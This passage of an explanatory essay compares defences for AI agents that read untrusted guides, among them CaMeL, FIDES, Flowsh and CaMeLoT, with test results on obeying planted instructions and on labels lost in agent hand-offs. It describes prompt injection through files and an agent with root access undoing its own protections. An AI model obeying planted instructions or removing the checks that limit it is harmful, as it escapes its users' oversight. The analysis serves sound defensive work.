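Much of the disagreement probably comes from CaMeL's policies. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) found that switching on the policy checks halved CaMeL's usefulness on the banking tasks. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without policies on a benchmark of industrial tasks, and completion still fell by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models. The average loss for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5, was 13.4 points. "Comparable" is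 therefore too generous for CaMeL with its full protection, although better models do seem to cope better with the restrictions.

Strong models also need less protection against the attacks in these benchmarks. In another test by Peters-Gill and colleagues, GPT-5.5 without CaMeL obeyed none of 949 planted instructions, and Fable 5 obeyed 1.5%. The researchers caution that attackers who adapt to the model would succeed more often.

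Garby and colleagues also doubt that users can fully trust either design. A system that tracks labels can miss information leaked through the choice of which step to run, and reviewers may struggle to tell a deliberate exception from a leak. The team built a small programming language for agents in which every value carries a label, and proved the language's guarantees with a proof checker. On AgentDojo's banking tasks, their agent was about as useful as CaMeL with CaMeL's policies turned off, and it resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks.

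### Can such an agent follow an outside guide?

Following a guide is about the worst case for these designs. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one fixed sequence of actions would complete it whatever the data contained. Applying a guide is not data-independent, because different guides require different sequences of actions. Many of AgentDojo's banking tasks involve reading a file and following its instructions. FIDES blocked most of the actions these tasks required, such as scheduling a payment, because reading the file had made the context untrusted. Costa and colleagues count these failures as intended. CaMeL has a similar difficulty, because its privileged model must write the program without seeing the guide.

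One way round this is to mark the guide as trusted. Garby and colleagues' language has an explicit command for such exceptions, so a reviewer can find every one. An exception for integrity leaves the confidentiality rules in force, so a trusted guide could direct the agent's actions but not override the rules on who may read the club's private data. However, the same problem then arises inside the agent. If the harness trusts Harbour's guide because its signature is valid, version 3 gets full authority over the settings despite its mistake. The harness should base its trust on somebody having reviewed the advice.

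Another option is to use the guide only to choose from a fixed menu. The secretary could list ten protections that the agent may switch on, and the quarantined model would answer yes or no for each, based on the guide. A malicious guide could then produce any of 1,024 (2^10) combinations, but it couldn't grant a permission that wasn't on the menu. If every item only tightens a limit, the worst outcomes are an agent that can't do its job and an agent with no new protection. This is an inference from how FIDES treats yes-or-no answers, and nobody appears to have tested it on security settings. The secretary would also need to know which ten protections to list.

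Flowsh offers the most practical route, because it asks the user to approve a change instead of simply blocking it. Its policy can reserve certain configuration files for trusted contexts. An agent that has read a web page can still prepare a change to one of those files, but the change waits for the user's approval. Tests suggest that Flowsh depends heavily on that approval when a task involves untrusted data. With no user available to approve actions, it completed 12 of the 33 runs that involved untrusted data, compared with all 18 that used only trusted data.

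Flowsh also stores labels with the files, so text that an agent saves from an untrusted page remains untrusted in later sessions. OpenClaw, by contrast, treats everything in its memory files as trusted. The labels add time, and Flowsh took 17% to 34% longer than the lax sandbox to complete tasks.

Approval can also become part of the agent's plan. Nikolaou and colleagues' system, CaMeLoT, checks CaMeL's program before any of it runs. For a security guide, an administrator could require A[¬change U approve], where U means "until". This rule means that on every path through the program, no change may happen until approval, and approval must eventually come. If the program breaks the rule, CaMeLoT shows the privileged model where, so the model can repair the plan. The check treats loops cautiously and may reject some safe plans. It also doesn't assess whether the approved change was a good idea.

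All of these systems depend on correct labels, which are hard to assign on the web. Flowsh gives everything from one site a single label, so SlowMist's GitHub repository would get the same label as an impostor's. *SPIDES* (2026), which applies the same approach to agents that use a browser, points out that a single page can mix text from the site's owner, its users and advertisers.

Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. If an agent reads a guide and passes a summary to a second agent that manages the settings, the second agent may treat the summary as its user's instructions. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that this can happen even when CaMeL protects each agent individually. Their solution sends instructions and outside data through separate channels and keeps the labels attached, but it reduced task completion by a further 3.2 points on average.

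### Who should be allowed to change the settings?

IMDA says the agent shouldn't be able to reach the most important safeguards. It makes users responsible for reviewing and tightening the permissive defaults in OpenClaw's other settings. It also advises against running the agent as root, as does the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences in its checklist.

SlowMist's method is hard to reconcile with this advice, because an agent with root access could undo the protections it installs. SlowMist could reasonably reply that few home users have a separate layer for these controls, and that limits the agent could remove are better than none.

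IMDA leaves open whether an agent may propose changes to its less critical settings. Its examples of actions that need human approval include making payments, deleting important data and running code in live systems, but not changing the agent's own configuration. Configuration changes should be on the list too, because they can determine which of the other actions need approval later.

IMDA also says that giving OpenClaw broader capabilities should be an intentional decision, not the result of overlooked defaults. The same reasoning applies to permissions that come from a guide nobody has read closely.
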